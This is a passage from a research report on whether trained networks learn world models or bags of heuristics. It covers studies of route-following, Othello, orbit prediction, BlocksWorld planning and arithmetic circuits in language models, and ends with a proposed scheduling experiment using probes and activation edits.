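| Valid routes, 10% replaced | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% replaced | 0% | 74% |

The shortest-route model scores very well on the first two measures, but replacing one turn in a hundred makes almost a third of its routes fail. The current intersection is still decodable, yet the model often fails to produce a valid route from there once it has left a familiar kind of route, as we would expect from pattern reuse.

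The compression and distinction scores are less convincing. Training on shortest routes teaches a model to give wasteful turns a low probability, so it may leave out a legal turn even if it represents the streets correctly. Compression is also all or nothing for each pair of sequences. A pair fails if a turn has a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other, because the threshold lies between them. Balogh and Jelasity object to such sensitive thresholds, so they searched for illegal moves in chess instead. The detour test is better evidence because it measures whether the model can still complete routes. The random-walk model failed half the compression tests but still completed 97% of its routes when detours replaced half its turns.

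Training on varied data helped in Othello too. The model trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after forced detours, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. The researchers also gave language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer but scored only 21% on compression. The best compression score was 53%, for Qwen 1.5 110B. These models are now well behind the frontier, so the scores are mainly useful for showing that a model can answer correctly without treating equivalent states consistently.

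### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model that has learned the state behind its data should find it easy to learn new tasks that depend on that state. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, until its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which follows Newton's law:

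F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Researchers searched for a formula that fitted the model's predictions to see what law it had applied. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all of them wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). The same search found the correct law all five times when it used the predictions of a simple predictor with direct access to the masses and positions.

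That comparison favours the simple predictor, because a planet's orbit barely depends on its own mass, so the transformer could not have worked out the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two correct force values from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a version on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motion reveals their masses. The formula was still wrong, with a force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

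The researchers ran a similar test in Othello, fine-tuning networks on small sets of boards with random yes-or-no labels. The networks tended to give two different boards the same label if the boards allowed the same moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, the boards it got wrong often had exactly the same legal moves as the correct ones. The networks seemed to generalise from what mattered for the next move rather than from the whole board.

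A transformer can learn something general and useful about the Othello board even if it scores poorly on tests of whether it tells different boards apart and treats identical boards alike. After training on Othello, one transformer learned to tell which player had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch. Yet it scored worse than the untrained one at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84), and about the same at treating identical boards alike.

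*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the planet result to the training set-up. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began with an unrelated embedding for each bin. Even after training, a linear probe on the embeddings explained only 86% of the variation in the coordinates, so distances are hard to compute from the embeddings. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added noise to the inputs during training, and varied how many earlier positions the network could see.

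| Positions visible | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

Under Newton's law, the last two positions are enough to predict the next one, at least over short time steps. With 100 positions, the network could instead fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue it, as in Johannes Kepler's description of planetary motion. Its predictions were also more accurate when it was given more positions. If this interpretation is right, a model that hasn't found Newton's law can still use a general rule. Fitting an ellipse works for any planet on such an orbit, though it doesn't help with a new task about forces.

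However, the evidence for both methods comes from linear probes, and part of the force result needs no law of gravity. For a short time step Δt,

acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

This is a weighted sum, so a linear probe could approximately recover the components of the force from any network that predicts the next position and retains the last two. The strength of the force is not a weighted sum of positions, so this can't explain the whole result. Liu and colleagues have a good explanation for why the original model might have failed, but they didn't test whether their own networks could learn a new task, so they haven't shown that those networks would pass the test the original model failed.

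### Legal actions and successful plans

Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, combined probes with a transfer test. They fine-tuned versions of the language model Gemma 2 9B on three kinds of BlocksWorld plans with three to five blocks: optimal solutions, random walks, and random walks that never returned to an earlier state. Each version reached the goal in at least 97% of new puzzles of the same size.

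A linear probe classified proposed actions as legal or illegal almost perfectly. Probes for the state of the puzzle recovered whether the arm was empty, but did poorly on which block was on top of which. The researchers then checked whether the models gave every legal action a higher probability than every illegal one, and whether the models could plan with more blocks.

| Training plans | Legal actions all ranked first | Goal reached, 6 blocks | Goal reached, 10 blocks | Plan fully legal, 10 blocks |
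|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 0% | 0% | 58% |
| Walks without repeats | 36% | 53% | 0% | 4% |
| Optimal solutions | 9% | 59% | 6% | 10% |

The model trained on random walks was the best at ranking legal actions and the worst at reaching goals in larger puzzles. Its training plans had only two to five actions, so it may have learned to stop early, which would also give it fewer chances to make an illegal move. Training on optimal solutions doesn't reward a model for giving legal but wasteful actions a high probability, so the 9% for the model trained that way is weak evidence that it can't recognise them.

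The probes for legality still worked with six to ten blocks, even in the model that never reached a goal. A representation can therefore carry over to larger problems even when the planning method does not. Emami and colleagues did not test whether the models use the represented legality. They also report no probe on Gemma before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the representation fine-tuning created.

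### How language models do arithmetic

These tests infer a model's method from its successes and failures. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the method directly by using patching to find the components that matter for short arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. They studied four language models with about 6 to 70 billion parameters. A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operation to the last token, and the MLPs in the middle and later layers produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of these layers were enough to perform each of the four basic operations.

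The researchers plotted which pairs of numbers make each neuron fire. They matched 91% of the important neurons to simple patterns, such as an even first number or a result within a certain range. For example, when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, one neuron makes answers in that range more likely. Suppose a second neuron does the same for answers that end in 8, and a third for answers between 140 and 165. For 226 − 68, the only number that all three make more likely is the correct answer, 158.

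Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. The researchers also used the patterns to choose which neurons to remove for an individual problem. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training the researchers examined. This is strong evidence that the neurons produce the answers, and that they did not replace an algorithm the model used earlier in training.

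The model's mistakes are also consistent with pattern matching. Problems that Llama3-8B got wrong matched slightly more patterns than those it got right, but the matching neurons gave less total support to the correct answer. There is no obvious reason why an algorithm that worked through the digits would fail this way.

Still, a rule that looks narrow can cover many cases. With numbers up to 1,000, about 26,000 subtractions have a result between 150 and 180. A neuron that detects all of them has already done an approximate subtraction, so it is far less narrow than a Sudoku rule tied to three cells.

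Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a more unified account after studying two of the same models and a newer Llama. They found that the models represent a number partly as a position along a line and partly as positions on circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, together forming a kind of helix. A model can then add numbers by adding angles, as on a clock. For 36 + 59, on the circle of ten, 6/10 of a turn plus 9/10 of a turn is one and a half turns, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle of 100, 0.36 of a turn plus 0.59 of a turn is 0.95 of a turn, the position of 95.

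Replacing GPT-J's activation for the first number with a helix built from nine quantities restored 7.21 logits of support for the right answer, compared with 8.34 for the actual activation and 6.13 for a standard nine-dimensional approximation. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then appear to build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

The two accounts are closer than their titles suggest. A neuron that fires for results ending in 5 repeats every ten numbers, so it could be an independent rule or one part of the clock. The difference depends on how the network gets from the two original helices to the helix for the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that it uses identities such as

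cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b)

but they could not isolate this step. They accept that the clock may be one method among several, and the helix for the sum explained less of Llama's behaviour than of the other models'. For integer division and multiplication by 1.5, even the helix for the original number did worse than the standard approximation.

This later work confirms that specialised neurons help produce the answers, but weakens the claim that they are unrelated. It doesn't establish a single algorithm, even for addition. Nikankin and colleagues also note that all the models they studied combine several digits into one token, so models that use a separate token for each digit may work differently.

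### People fail such tests too

One objection is that these tests demand more of models than we demand of people. People estimate, use rules of thumb and struggle with unfamiliar wording, but few would conclude from such failures that they cannot reason. In the psychologist Peter Wason's card task, most people fail to pick the cards that could disprove a rule about letters and numbers. Many more succeed when a rule with the same logical form is about who may drink alcohol.

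The objection is right that failing a renamed problem doesn't rule out reasoning. A model might have a general rule but fail to apply it because the words trigger competing associations. QwQ-32B provides weak evidence for this. Its accuracy on renamed puzzles rose slightly when researchers added random vectors to its early layers, perhaps because this disrupted the words' usual meanings. But the model also scored only modestly with invented words, which should trigger fewer associations. This suggests that competing associations aren't the whole explanation.

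But we can't excuse every failure by comparing models with people. In the study of hidden singles in Sudoku, people applied the technique to new digits, but most of the networks did not. If a taxi driver could follow familiar routes but got lost after one detour, we would conclude that the driver had learned the routes and not the map. And when a model fails a test, the fact that some people fail it too is no reason to think the model is reasoning. Evidence for a general rule has to come from success on problems that stored associations don't cover.

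### An experiment with three meetings

The following experiment is original to this report and untested. A language model has to schedule three meetings, A, B and C, at 9, 10 and 11 o'clock, one in each slot. One constraint rules out a slot for C. The other requires A and B to be in consecutive slots in a given order. The model must then say which meeting is at 10.

| Case | C cannot be at | Order | Schedule | At 10 |
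|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | B straight after A | A, B, C | B |
| 2 | 11 | B straight after A | C, A, B | A |
| 3 | 9 | A straight after B | B, A, C | A |
| 4 | 11 | A straight after B | C, B, A | B |

Changing either constraint changes the answer, while changing both leaves it the same. The experimenter trains the model on many scheduling problems, including cases 1 to 3 but never case 4, and measures

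m = logit of B − logit of A

A lookup table, a bag of heuristics and a general procedure could all use the same internal copy of the constraints, as the imagined Sudoku solvers could. Here the heuristics are one rule for C's unavailable slot and another for the order, while the general procedure eliminates every schedule that breaks a constraint.

The bag can get all three training cases right. Suppose m is −4 in case 2, moving C's unavailable slot from 11 to 9 adds 8, and reversing the order subtracts 8. Then m is +4 in case 1 and −4 in case 3, both correct. In case 4, though, m is −4 − 8 = −12, so the bag gives A with high confidence when the answer is B.

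The experiment has six parts:

- **Probe.** A linear probe predicts which slot C can't have. Every prompt mentions all three times, the wording varies, and a classifier trained on the text alone serves as a control.
- **Edit to one constraint.** The base is case 2 and the donor is case 3, which both have the answer A. The experimenter copies only the component along the probe's direction, so that the model represents case 1. The answer should become B, which a patch that merely carried over the donor's answer could not produce.
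- **Joint edit.** The experimenter also copies the component for the order, turning case 2 into case 3. The answer should return to A.
- **Placebo.** Each prompt mentions that coffee arrives at 9 or at 11. An equally strong edit along the direction for the coffee's arrival should not change the answer.
- **Removed constraint.** The prompt mentions C's clash but adds that it no longer applies. With B straight after A, either A or B can now be at 10. It should make no difference to m whether the cancelled clash was at 9 or 11.
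- **Unseen combination.** The model receives case 4 as text. The experimenter also creates it internally by reversing only the order in case 2.

| Test | Lookup table | Bag of heuristics | General procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Edit to one constraint | B | B | B |
| Joint edit | A | A | A |
| Placebo | A | A | A |
| Change in m when the cancelled clash moves from 11 to 9 | No entry | +8 | 0 |
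| Unseen combination | No entry | A | B |

The first four rows are the same for all three mechanisms and check that the edits change the intended constraints. The last two rows test how the model uses those constraints. A real network always gives some output, so "no entry" would probably appear as a guess or as the answer to a similar training problem. The four-point contrast also distinguishes the bag from the general procedure. Starting from case 2, the contrast is 0 for the bag, because the votes are added together, and −16 for a general procedure with a gap of 4 logits in every case.

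A model could fail the removed-constraint test because it misread the prompt. If the probe output still shows C as barred from the slot after the prompt cancels the clash, the error is in how the model represents the constraints and not necessarily in how it schedules. Similarly, a model probably has trouble reading the constraints if it fails case 4 when the case is given as text but passes when the experimenter creates the case in the model's internal representations.

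One correct answer in case 4 would not be enough to show a general rule, since a bag of narrow rules could happen to include one that covers that combination. The experimenter should repeat the test with more meetings and slots, leaving out a different combination each time. A complete set of narrow rules would remain possible but become less plausible as the number of unseen combinations grew. The experimenter also has to control the training data, because a commercial language model was probably trained on many scheduling puzzles like case 4. Training a small model from scratch would avoid this problem.
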